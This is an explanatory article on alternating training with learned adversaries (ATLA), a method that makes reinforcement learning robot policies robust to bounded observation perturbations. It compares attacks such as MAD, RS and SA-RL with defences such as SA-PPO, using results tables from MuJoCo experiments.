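# Alternating training of reinforcement learning policies against learned observation attackers

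## What is an observation attack on a trained policy?

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) is a method for making a reinforcement learning policy robust to small, deliberate errors in what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) and tested it on simulated robots. The method trains two neural networks in turns. The victim is the policy that controls the robot. The adversary, or attacker, alters the victim's observations within a fixed limit to lower the victim's reward. PA-ATLA, a 2022 variant, also alternates training but uses a different adversary design.

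The concern comes from image classification, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. In 2017 several groups showed that policies for Atari games have the same weakness. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning. Its threat model assumes an attacker who can reach, or at least infer, the channel through which observations arrive. Robustness to such an attacker also helps when there is no attack, because real sensors make errors, and a policy that can handle the worst error of a given size can handle milder ones too.

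### Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning describes a control task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, R, p, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. At each step, the policy chooses an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state contains joint angles and velocities, the action sets the motor torques, and the reward increases mainly with forward speed.

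A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy starting in state s, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Published scores are usually undiscounted sums of reward over an episode, averaged over many episodes. The score without any attack is called the natural reward.

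Most victims in the ATLA literature learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than its critic, a learned value function, had predicted. It then adjusts the policy network to make the better actions more probable. After a few passes over a batch of data, it collects fresh data with the new policy. Too large an adjustment on one batch can ruin the policy, so PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive to move an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The critic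 learns V(s) rather than Q(s, a), which matters for attackers.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced a formal model of observation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An SA-MDP is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ) that adds to an ordinary MDP a rule B, which gives the set B(s) of observations the adversary may show in each state s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation ν(s) from that set. The victim draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and next state depend on a and the true state s. Without B, the adversary could hide the state completely, which would make the problem trivial. In the robot experiments, B(s) is a box around s, so at every step the adversary may shift each coordinate of the observation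 by at most ε, the budget.

An observation attack changes what the policy observes, but not the true state. A wrong GPS reading may lead a car to steer into a wall, but the reading itself does not move the car. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, with an attacker that alters the observed state and leaves the underlying MDP unchanged. Robust MDPs, an older model, instead take the worst case over transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or leg length. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, a learned opponent acts on the environment directly and can change its state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts all of these into one framework, where the attacker may act on any part of the MDP, from the observations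 to the transitions. A robot that has been pushed can still sense where it has landed, whereas a robot under an observation attack has false information about where it is.

The SA-MDP also differs from the partially observable MDP, the standard model of noisy sensors, because an adversary in an SA-MDP may choose whichever observation is worst for the particular policy it faces. In a partially observable MDP, the probability of each observation in each state is fixed in advance.

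A toy example from Zhang and colleagues (2020) shows how much an observation attack can reduce a policy's value. There are three states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The second action earns the reward in state 1, and the first action earns it in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state. Suppose an adversary can show the policy any state in place of the true one. It shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then picks the wrong action every time and its value falls to 0, so the best policy for the MDP can be the worst one for the SA-MDP. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of 50, with or without the adversary.

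### The robots and their budgets

Experiments on ATLA mostly use four robots from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two and move in a vertical plane, and Ant has four and moves in three dimensions. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, list the same sizes and budgets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021:

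| Robot | Observation dimension | Action dimension | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 |

The budget applies to normalised observations, in which every coordinate has roughly the same spread. A budget of 0.15 therefore allows a shift of about 15 per cent of a standard deviation in each coordinate. That is a small error for any single sensor, but the adversary can choose the directions of all 111 shifts on Ant together, and can change them at every step.

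### Two sources of weakness

Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons why such small shifts do harm. The first is the neural network itself. It is a highly non-linear function, and training does nothing in particular to make it smooth, so two nearly identical observations can produce very different actions. Image classifiers have the same weakness. The second is the behaviour that the policy has learned, which would remain a problem even if the network were perfect. Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who must cross a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but in fog the wide one is better, however steady the traveller's step, because the narrow bridge leaves no room for error.

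Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that the second weakness exists by itself, using a victim without a neural network. The victim moves about a small grid with a target worth +1, which ends the game, and traps worth −1 each. Its policy is a table with one move per cell, and policy iteration, an exact method for small MDPs, computes the best such table. Without an attack, the victim walks straight to the target. The adversary can report a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) in place of the true one. The table still holds the right move for every cell, but the right move for one cell can be harmful in the cell next to it. With a well-chosen adversary, the victim never reaches the target and keeps running into a trap indefinitely.

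Zhang and colleagues give the victim's reward in this case as minus infinity. That must be an undiscounted sum, because at their discount of 0.9 the total penalty would be at most 10 even with a trap at every step. The example still shows that a policy can be vulnerable when there is no network to make smoother. A path around a trap has to turn somewhere, so some neighbouring cells must require different moves.

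A real victim has both weaknesses at once, and we can't tell from a low score under attack which of them the attacker used. The remedy for the first is a smoother network, while the second requires a different route, which the victim can learn only by encountering the errors during training.

### Attacks that need no learned attacker

Before ATLA, attackers computed each false observation separately, using a fixed method. The simplest method adds random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget. It requires no knowledge of the victim and serves mainly as a baseline.

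The critic-based attack goes back to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017). It searches for the observation that leads the victim to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, either by trying several random shifts and keeping the worst or by following the gradient of a loss function. The attack relies on a well-trained Q-function, which PPO does not learn, so experimenters attacking PPO have searched for the observation with the lowest V instead. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that this is the wrong target, because it finds an observation that resembles a bad state, and the action suited to that state may not be bad in the robot's true state.

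Zhang and colleagues proposed two replacements that do not use the victim's critic. The maximal action difference attack (MAD, also called MaxDiff) picks the observation that most changes the victim's action distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The attack does not take reward into account, so it may pick an observation that changes the victim's actions a lot without lowering its reward.

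The Robust Sarsa attack (RS) learns a new Q-function from the fixed victim's behaviour, then uses it to run the critic-based attack. A penalty during learning keeps this Q-function from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since such sharp changes would mislead the attacker. The penalty can make the attack much stronger. Against an undefended Hopper policy, the attack reduced the reward to 2757 without the penalty and to 779 with it.

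Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran all four attacks on victims that had learned by ordinary PPO. The average episode rewards were:

| Robot | No attack | Random | Critic-based | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 |

RS did the most damage on every robot, partly because each RS score is the lowest over 30 separately trained Q-functions. The critic-based attack did less harm than uniform noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, although scores varied so much between episodes that the order of the two is uncertain. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a one-step attack on the PPO critic as a way to simulate a computationally intensive trained adversary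 with a single gradient computation. These scores suggest that such an attack is a poor substitute. On the code page for ATLA, Zhang, Chen and colleagues call the random and critic-based attacks relatively weak and unsuitable for evaluating PPO policies.

### Smoothing the network, and training on weak attacks

The first remedy makes the network less sensitive to changes in its observations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the best possible adversary can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant α times the largest change that any allowed observation can cause in the policy's action distribution. The smoothness regularizer therefore adds a penalty on this change to the training objective. For each state the victim visits, an inner search finds the observation within the budget that changes the action distribution most, and training then reduces that change. PPO trained with this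 penalty and no attacker is called SA-PPO.

The theorem is a better guide to what kind of remedy should help than to how much it will help. At γ = 0.99 the constant α is about 19,800 times the largest possible one-step reward, while no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward in value. The bound is therefore informative only where the action distributions differ by less than about one per cent. The case for SA-PPO has to rest on experiments, where it improves robustness but can lower the natural reward. On HalfCheetah in the 2021 tests, it raised the reward under the RS attack from 489 to 3283, but the natural reward fell from 7117 to 3632. On Hopper, a heavy penalty cut the natural reward to 1436, against 3705 at the setting chosen for the main comparison, and no penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried made SA-PPO as robust as ATLA.

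The other remedy is to attack the victim while it learns. Pattanaik and colleagues did this with their own critic-based attack, but they wanted policies that tolerate changes in friction or mass, and tested for that. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the same kind of training against stronger observation attacks, it did not reliably improve robustness and often reduced the natural reward. For PPO, this is because the training attack searched for observations with a low V. Such an attack often does little more harm than noise, so a victim can withstand it without learning anything about the observations that would do real damage.

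A better critic would not remove the difficulty entirely, because an ordinary Q-function estimates the return assuming that the victim acts on true observations from the next step onwards. An attacker guided by it therefore looks for the action that would do the most harm if the attack ended after this step. It cannot find a false observation that does little harm now but moves the victim into a state where the next false observation will make it fall.

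## How is the strongest attacker on a fixed policy found?

An attacker can learn to plan ahead through reinforcement learning, just as the victim learned its task, as long as the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker learns.

### The victim becomes part of the environment

If the victim's policy never changes, the victim picks each action with fixed probabilities given the observation it sees, just as the environment responds with fixed probabilities to each action. The attacker can therefore treat the victim and the environment as one larger environment. This gives a new MDP with the same states and discount factor, in which the attacker's action in state s is the observation ŝ that it shows the victim.

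Zhang and colleagues (2020) state this reduction as a lemma. The transition probability of the new MDP is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

which is the ordinary transition probability averaged over the actions the victim might take in response to ŝ. For any ŝ in the allowed set B(s), the attacker's reward is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)].

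This is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed. Several actions may lead to the same s′, so the fraction averages their rewards, weighting each action by the probability that it was the one that led there.

For an observation outside B(s), the attacker receives a constant reward C, set low enough that it never benefits from leaving B(s). One step at C followed by the highest possible rewards must give a lower return than the worst outcome of staying within B(s). If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any C below −100 is low enough.

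When we multiply R̂ by p̂ to compute an expected reward, the denominator cancels, leaving the equation for the victim's value under attack with every reward negated. The attacker's value is therefore the negative of the victim's, so an attacker that maximises its own value minimises the victim's.

Russo and Proutiere had already published the same construction in July 2019, in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as concurrent work. Russo and Proutiere's version has no constant C because the attacker can choose only allowed observations. They also point out that the attacker may have other aims. For example, an attacker that wanted to waste the victim's energy could take the energy spent at each step as its reward.

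*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the reduction to attackers that can also alter the true state, the action or the reward. It splits each time step into four, one for each opportunity to interfere, and uses a discount of γ^(1/4) so that the four steps together discount as much as one original step.

### Why an optimal attacker exists

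Once the attack is an ordinary MDP, the standard theory of MDPs applies to it. The victim's value V under the best possible attack satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

We can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99 per cent of the initial error.

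In each state, the optimal attacker shows an observation that attains the minimum. This one rule gives the victim its lowest possible value from every starting state. A deterministic attacker is enough, because choosing at random would average over values, and an average is never lower than the lowest value in it. The attacker in the earlier grid example is deterministic.

McMahan and colleagues show that the strongest attacker on a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time if the problem is finite and the attacker knows its probabilities. But they prove that finding the victim's best defence, even approximately, is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations.

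The argument assumes that the victim acts on its current observation alone. If the victim has a memory, the same observation can produce different actions at different times, so the attacker has to take the memory into account. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore gave the attacker a recurrent network whenever the victim had one.

### One-step and planning attackers

A two-step example shows what planning adds. The victim starts in a room where the attacker can show it the true state or one of two false observations, x and y. The victim's first action leads either to open floor, where it earns 2, or to a trap, where it loses 10, and the episode then ends. For now, the attacker cannot change anything in the second step.

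| Observation shown | First reward | Next state | Second reward | Victim's return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2 | Open floor | 2 | 3.8 |
| x | 0 | Open floor | 2 | 1.8 |
| y | 1 | Trap | −10 | −8 |

A one-step attacker looks only at the first reward, so it shows x and leaves the victim with a return of 1.8.

A planning attacker uses backward induction, solving the last step first. Its rewards are the victim's with the sign reversed, so the last step is worth −2 to it on the open floor and +10 in the trap. It then adds the discounted value of the next state to the first reward. Showing the true state is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8, x is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and y is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The attacker therefore shows y, although this lets the victim earn 1 now. It would make the same choice at any discount factor above 1/12.

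An accurate Q-function for the unattacked victim would also lead the attacker to y here, because it includes the loss in the trap. But suppose the trap closes only if the victim receives a second false observation, and a victim that receives a true one avoids the trap and earns 2. The Q-function then puts the victim's return at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 after y and 1.8 after x, so a critic-based attacker shows x. Backward induction still finds y, because it uses the second state's value under attack, which is −10 for the victim.

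For a deterministic victim, Russo and Proutiere write the attacker's value for showing the observation ŝ as minus the Q-value of the action that ŝ triggers. This Q-function is for the victim *under attack*, whereas the critic-based and RS attacks use the Q-function for the victim without an attack.

MAD has a similar limitation. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) constructs small MDPs in which MAD, RS and two other common attacks can miss the best attack. In one example, with numbers filled in, a victim can take a safe route worth 6, or a risky route on which it usually acts well and earns 8 on average. An attacker can lower the average on the risky route to 5. The best attack then makes the victim choose the risky route more often, even though the victim already prefers it. An attack that tries to prevent the victim's favourite action pushes it towards the safe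 route. MAD ignores reward, so it may push in either direction.

### The SA-RL algorithm

A robot's observations are continuous, and the attacker does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot use backward induction. Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead represented the attacker as a neural network and trained it by PPO. Sun and colleagues later named this attack SA-RL. It starts with a fixed victim, a budget ε and an untrained attacker network, and repeats these steps:

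1. The attacker receives the true state s. Its network gives a probability distribution over changes, and the attacker samples a change Δ from it, with one number for each coordinate of the observation.
2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and clips the result to the budget. On Hopper, where ε is 0.075, a proposed shift of 0.2 in some coordinate becomes 0.075.
3. The victim receives the clipped observation ŝ and acts on it. The environment returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′.
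4. The algorithm stores the state, the change, the negated reward and the next state, (s, Δ, −r, s′).
5. After a full batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

Clipping makes the constant C unnecessary, since the attacker cannot exceed the budget. The stored action is the change before clipping, so clipping acts as part of the environment. The attacker's own critic lets it plan ahead. If a change slightly reduces the attacker's immediate reward but moves the robot into a state where the next attack will succeed, the critic's prediction for that state is high, and PPO makes the change more probable.

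The SA-RL attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients. MAD and RS both differentiate through the victim's network to find how its action would change with a slightly different observation. In SA-RL, PPO differentiates only the attacker's own probability of choosing Δ and multiplies the result by a measure of how well Δ turned out, which the attacker gets by running the victim and recording the rewards. The attacker does need the true states, the rewards and a great many episodes against the same victim, which a laboratory can supply more easily than an outside attacker can.

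Knowledge of the victim can still help the attacker. Russo and Proutiere trained their attackers mainly with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and tested one on MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill and loses one point per step. The victim's average score was −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack and −163 under the trained attacker. It fell to −174 when the attacker also used the victim's gradients during training to decide which observation changes to try.

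### The 2021 results

Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran SA-RL on ordinary PPO and SA-PPO victims, alongside the four attacks from the previous section and the snooping attack (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019). The snooping attack trains a copy of the victim from recorded behaviour, runs MAD on the copy, and shows the resulting observations to the real victim. Every score is an average over 50 episodes.

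| Robot | Victim | No attack | Snooping | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3167 | 2234 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3705 | 2509 | 1130 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4472 | 2786 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4487 | 3928 | 3808 | 2908 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7117 | 1637 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3632 | 3616 | 3283 | 3028 |
| Ant | PPO | 5687 | 3668 | 268 | −872 |
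| Ant | SA-PPO | 4292 | 4079 | 3412 | 2511 |

SA-RL produced the lowest average reward in every row. Its scores on HalfCheetah and Ant were negative because it made the robots move backwards, whereas under RS they stopped making progress but still earned a small positive reward.

The smoothness regularizer in SA-PPO still gave a good deal of protection. On Ant, SA-RL cut the SA-PPO victim's reward by about 40 per cent, while the ordinary PPO victim's reward fell below zero. But the RS attack had made the SA-PPO victim look considerably safer than it was. The victim scored 3412 under RS and 2511 under SA-RL.

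To get each SA-RL score, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against the victim, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the lowest average reward that any of them produced. They made only 30 attempts with RS, so the larger number of attempts may explain some of SA-RL's advantage. The lowest of many noisy averages is also likely to be lower than the true average reward under that attacker.

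On Ant, this second effect is too small to matter much. The PPO victim's reward under SA-RL had a standard deviation of 436 between episodes, so a 50-episode average has a standard error of about 62. If 150 attackers were all equally good, the lowest of their averages would fall about 160 points below the true value, well below the 1140-point gap between RS and SA-RL. On Hopper, however, SA-PPO's scores under the two attacks, 1130 and 1076, are too close to show that either attack is stronger.

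### Optimal in formulation but not in practice

Zhang and colleagues call their attack "optimal", in quotation marks. Sun and colleagues give a precise definition, under which an attack has an optimal formulation if every exact solution of its objective is a strongest possible attacker. SA-RL meets this definition, but MAD and RS do not. Because the definition covers only the objective, it doesn't guarantee that PPO will find an exact solution from a limited number of episodes.

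The scores show that PPO often does not find the optimal attacker, which would leave the victim with no more reward than any other attack within the same budget. In the full 2021 results, RS left five of the 28 victims with a lower average reward than SA-RL did. Some of those differences could be noise. On Walker2d, a PPO victim with a recurrent network scored 1259 under RS and 1523 under SA-RL, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. The evidence from Ant is much clearer, since PA-AD, a later learned attacker that uses the victim's gradients, reduced the same PPO victim to −2580.

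One likely reason is that the attacker has to choose many more numbers than the victim. On Ant, the victim chooses 8 at each step, while an SA-RL attacker must choose 111. Image observations make the problem far worse. On the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, Sun and colleagues found that SA-RL lowered a victim's score only from 21 to 20. At the same budget, a simple attack that made the victim's best action less likely lowered the score to −10.

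Russo and Proutiere had more success on Pong by reducing each image to four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two bats. Their attacker could shift one of these positions by a single pixel, and after 500 episodes of training it reduced the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. Moving an object by a pixel changes the image much more than Sun and colleagues allowed, so the comparison is uneven.

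However many attackers the experimenter trains, the victim's average reward against any one of them is only an upper bound on its true worst-case reward. So is the worst-attack score, which is the lowest average reward over all the attacks tried. A low score proves that the victim is vulnerable, but a victim may score high only because the attackers did not learn well enough.

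## How does alternating training work?

ATLA trains an SA-RL attacker alongside the victim, so that each learns against the latest version of the other.

### The objective

Let J(π, ν) be the victim's expected return when it follows the policy π and the attacker ν chooses its observations. ATLA looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν),

where ν can show only observations within the budget. The inner minimum is the problem that SA-RL tackles, and the outer maximum picks the victim whose lowest return is highest. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the solution as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing its own policy alone.

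Solving the max-min problem as stated would require a fully trained attacker for every version of the victim. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports training each SA-RL attacker for 2 million steps to test a finished victim. An ATLA victim goes through about 2,400 updates, so training a new attacker for that long after each update would take almost 5 billion steps. ATLA instead keeps a single attacker and improves it slightly each time the victim changes. This replaces the max-min problem with two ordinary reinforcement learning problems, although solving them in turn does not guarantee an equilibrium.

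### One round of training

The victim and the attacker both start untrained. Each round then has four steps:

1. The algorithm freezes the attacker's weights and runs the victim under attack for a batch of steps. It stores the altered observation, the action, the reward and the next altered observation, (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′).
2. PPO uses this batch to update the victim.
3. The algorithm freezes the updated victim and runs a second batch. This time it stores the attacker's data, (s, Δ, −r, s′).
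4. PPO uses the second batch to update the attacker.

Steps 3 and 4 are the SA-RL attack, limited to a single update. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues run the attack with the ATLA training program by setting the victim's learning rate to zero.

The attacker and the victim need separate batches, even though both are active in each, because PPO learns only from data that the current policies produced. The victim is part of the attacker's environment, and step 2 has just changed the victim, so the attacker can't reuse the earlier batch. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, this mutual dependence doubles the number of environment steps and has limited earlier work on alternating training to on-policy algorithms. The order of the two halves matters little. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 algorithm updates the victim first, while Andam and colleagues update the attacker first.

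The attacker has to keep learning because a victim can adapt too closely to a fixed one. Suppose an attacker always overstates Hopper's forward lean by 0.075, the full budget. The victim can learn to subtract 0.075 from what it observes, which makes that attacker harmless. But a new attacker that understates the lean by 0.075 would cause an error of 0.15, twice as large as before the victim adapted. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017), which introduced the force-based method RARL, gives the same reason for training an adversary continually.

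### Who sees the true state

The attacker's policy and critic receive the true state, while the victim's policy and critic receive the altered observation during both training and testing.

A simulator provides the true state, so the victim could in principle train on it. Zhang and colleagues tried using true states to train the victim's policy and its advantage function, which estimates how much better an action was than the critic had predicted. The victim performed worse, which they attributed to departing from the SA-MDP model.

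The policy update goes wrong if the stored observation is the true one instead of the one the attacker showed the victim. Suppose Hopper's true lean is 0.3, the attacker shows 0.225, and the victim pushes too weakly and falls. PPO should make that push less likely when the victim observes 0.225. If the stored observation is 0.3, PPO changes the response to 0.3 instead, and the victim may make the same mistake the next time it observes 0.225. The update is also miscalculated, because PPO compares the action's new probability with its old one, and the victim drew the action from its distribution for 0.225, not the one for 0.3.

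The case against a critic that sees the true state is weaker. With a fixed attacker and a memoryless victim, the true state determines the expected return, whereas the same altered observation may come from several true states with different expected returns. Such a critic could therefore predict returns more accurately. It would not bias the policy update, because its prediction does not depend on the victim's action. Zhang and colleagues describe only changing the policy and critic together and give no scores, so the drop in performance may have come entirely from the change to the policy.

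### The settings and what they do

For victims without a memory, Zhang and colleagues used these settings:

| Robot | Training steps | Victim's learning rate | Attacker's learning rate | Victim's entropy bonus | Attacker's entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 million | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 million | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
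| Ant | 10 million | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The learning rates are those of the policy networks. The critics have their own.

**Updates per round.** The victim and the attacker each get one update per round, a choice that Zhang and colleagues did not tune. PPO's clipping discourages large changes in a single update, so each player trains against an opponent that has changed only a little since the player's last update. But one update is too few for the attacker to find its best response to any particular victim. More attacker updates per round would bring it closer, but each one needs another batch of data. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training methods, also uses one update each on the walking robots, but uses four attacker updates per round on a car-racing game with image observations.

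Chen and colleagues report that the released ATLA settings train the victim for 2,441 batches of 2,048 steps, or about 5 million steps. The attacker needs the same number of additional steps. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a batch holds about two full episodes, or more if the robot falls early.

Ordinary PPO and SA-PPO trained for 2 million steps on the three smaller robots. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for more steps because training against an adversary usually takes longer to converge. They say longer training does not help ordinary PPO against strong attacks, but they do not say whether it would help SA-PPO.

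The victim and the attacker each have their own policy network and value network, all with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The two value networks predict the same return with opposite signs, but from different inputs, since only the attacker's receives the true state. Separate networks also allow separate learning rates. A small search led to an attacker learning rate about three times the victim's on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but only a quarter of the victim's on Walker2d and a fifth on Ant.

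**Entropy bonus.** PPO can add a small multiple of the action distribution's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the training objective so that the policy keeps trying different actions. Ordinary PPO used no such bonus on these robots, but Zhang and colleagues found that an ATLA victim sometimes needs one because learning under attack is harder. Without it, the victim might settle early on a cautious movement that survives the first attacks and stop trying faster ones.

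The original code lets the attacker use its full budget from the first round. In Andam and colleagues' version, the budget for attacks on the victim during its training starts at zero and grows to its full size over the first three quarters of training, while the attacker always practises with the full budget. They consider the gradual increase important for the victim's convergence. A victim that cannot yet walk earns little reward whatever it does, and a strong attacker makes it even harder for PPO to identify which actions were good. Pinto and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary that can apply strong enough forces can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

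### How ATLA differs from RARL

RARL also trains a victim and an adversary in turns, but its adversary pushes the robot. It applies a force to the foot on Hopper, to both feet on Walker2d, and to the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that still work when the robot's mass or the ground's friction differs from the simulator's, and they treated such differences as extra forces. Both players observe the true state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's.

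The RARL adversary chooses far fewer numbers than an ATLA attacker: 2 instead of 11 on Hopper, 4 instead of 17 on Walker2d, and 6 instead of 17 on HalfCheetah.

A more basic difference appears when we freeze the adversary and ask what problem the victim has to solve. In RARL, a fixed adversary applies each force f with a fixed probability ν(f | s) in each state. Averaging over the forces gives new transition probabilities,

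p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_f ν(f | s) p(s′ | s, a, f),

which depend only on the current state and action. The victim observes that state, so it faces an ordinary MDP with different physics. A memoryless policy can be optimal.

In ATLA, the frozen attacker leaves the physics unchanged but replaces the true state s with an observation ŝ, drawn with probability ν(ŝ | s). Zhang and colleagues show that this makes the victim's problem a partially observable MDP. Suppose Hopper leans forward by 0.05 at one moment and backward by 0.05 at another. With a budget of 0.075, the attacker can report an upright robot both times. The two situations call for opposite corrections, but a memoryless victim has to respond to both in the same way. A victim with memory could use its earlier observations to tell them apart.

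Training the victim is therefore harder in ATLA than in RARL. Even with unlimited training against a frozen attacker, a memoryless victim might not learn the best response, because that response may require memory.

### Results for victims without a memory

Zhang and colleagues compared memoryless ATLA victims with ordinary PPO, SA-PPO and victims trained on the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. The worst-attack scores were:

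| Robot | PPO | Critic-based training | SA-PPO | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 1076 | 976 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 733 | 2908 | 2213 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 3028 | 2170 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 2511 | 33 |

ATLA scored higher than both ordinary PPO and critic-based training on all four robots. On Hopper and Walker2d, critic-based training scored lower than ordinary PPO. Like ATLA, critic-based training exposes the victim to false observations, so its low scores suggest that the strength of the training attacker matters a lot.

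In the 2021 paper's table, SA-PPO scored higher than memoryless ATLA on every robot, although the paper's text says memoryless ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. ATLA victims with a memory did outperform SA-PPO on those two robots, scoring 1224 on Hopper and 3219 on Walker2d.

On Hopper the gap of 100 points is smaller than its standard error of about 112, so neither method is clearly ahead. On Walker2d the gap of 695 is more than three standard errors. These standard errors reflect only the variation between episodes for one trained victim per method, so another training run could give a different gap.

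Andam and colleagues found the same ranking when they trained both kinds of victim with new code, for 2 million steps each. Under the worst attack, the smoothness-regularized and ATLA victims scored 1129 and 869 on Hopper, 401 and 222 on Walker2d, and 3796 and 343 on HalfCheetah. Only the HalfCheetah gap is large compared with the variation in their scores. Their ATLA victims also had less than half the training of the originals.

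In the 2021 tests, ATLA also lowered the natural reward relative to ordinary PPO on all four robots, which is not surprising because the victim never trains on true observations. ATLA's natural reward was higher than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah (5417 against 3632) and Ant (4894 against 4292), but lower on Hopper (2559 against 3705) and Walker2d (3138 against 4487). The choice between the two methods on HalfCheetah therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

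The score of 33 on Ant means that the strongest attack stopped the robot almost completely. A possible reason is that alternating training had apparently done little to smooth the network. The MAD attack, which mainly tests smoothness, reduced the ATLA victim's reward on Ant to 1891, close to the 1759 of ordinary PPO, while the SA-PPO victim kept 4662.

A likely reason is that Ant's observation is large, with 111 dimensions. The victim learns to resist only the combinations of shifts that the attacker tries, whereas the smoothness regularizer covers all combinations at once by computing bounds on how far the network's output can move.

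### Can more smoothing replace the attacker?

Increasing κ, the weight on SA-PPO's penalty, produces a smoother policy. If SA-PPO's remaining weakness lay only in the network, raising κ should remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hopper by raising κ as high as 1, whereas the main comparison uses 0.03.

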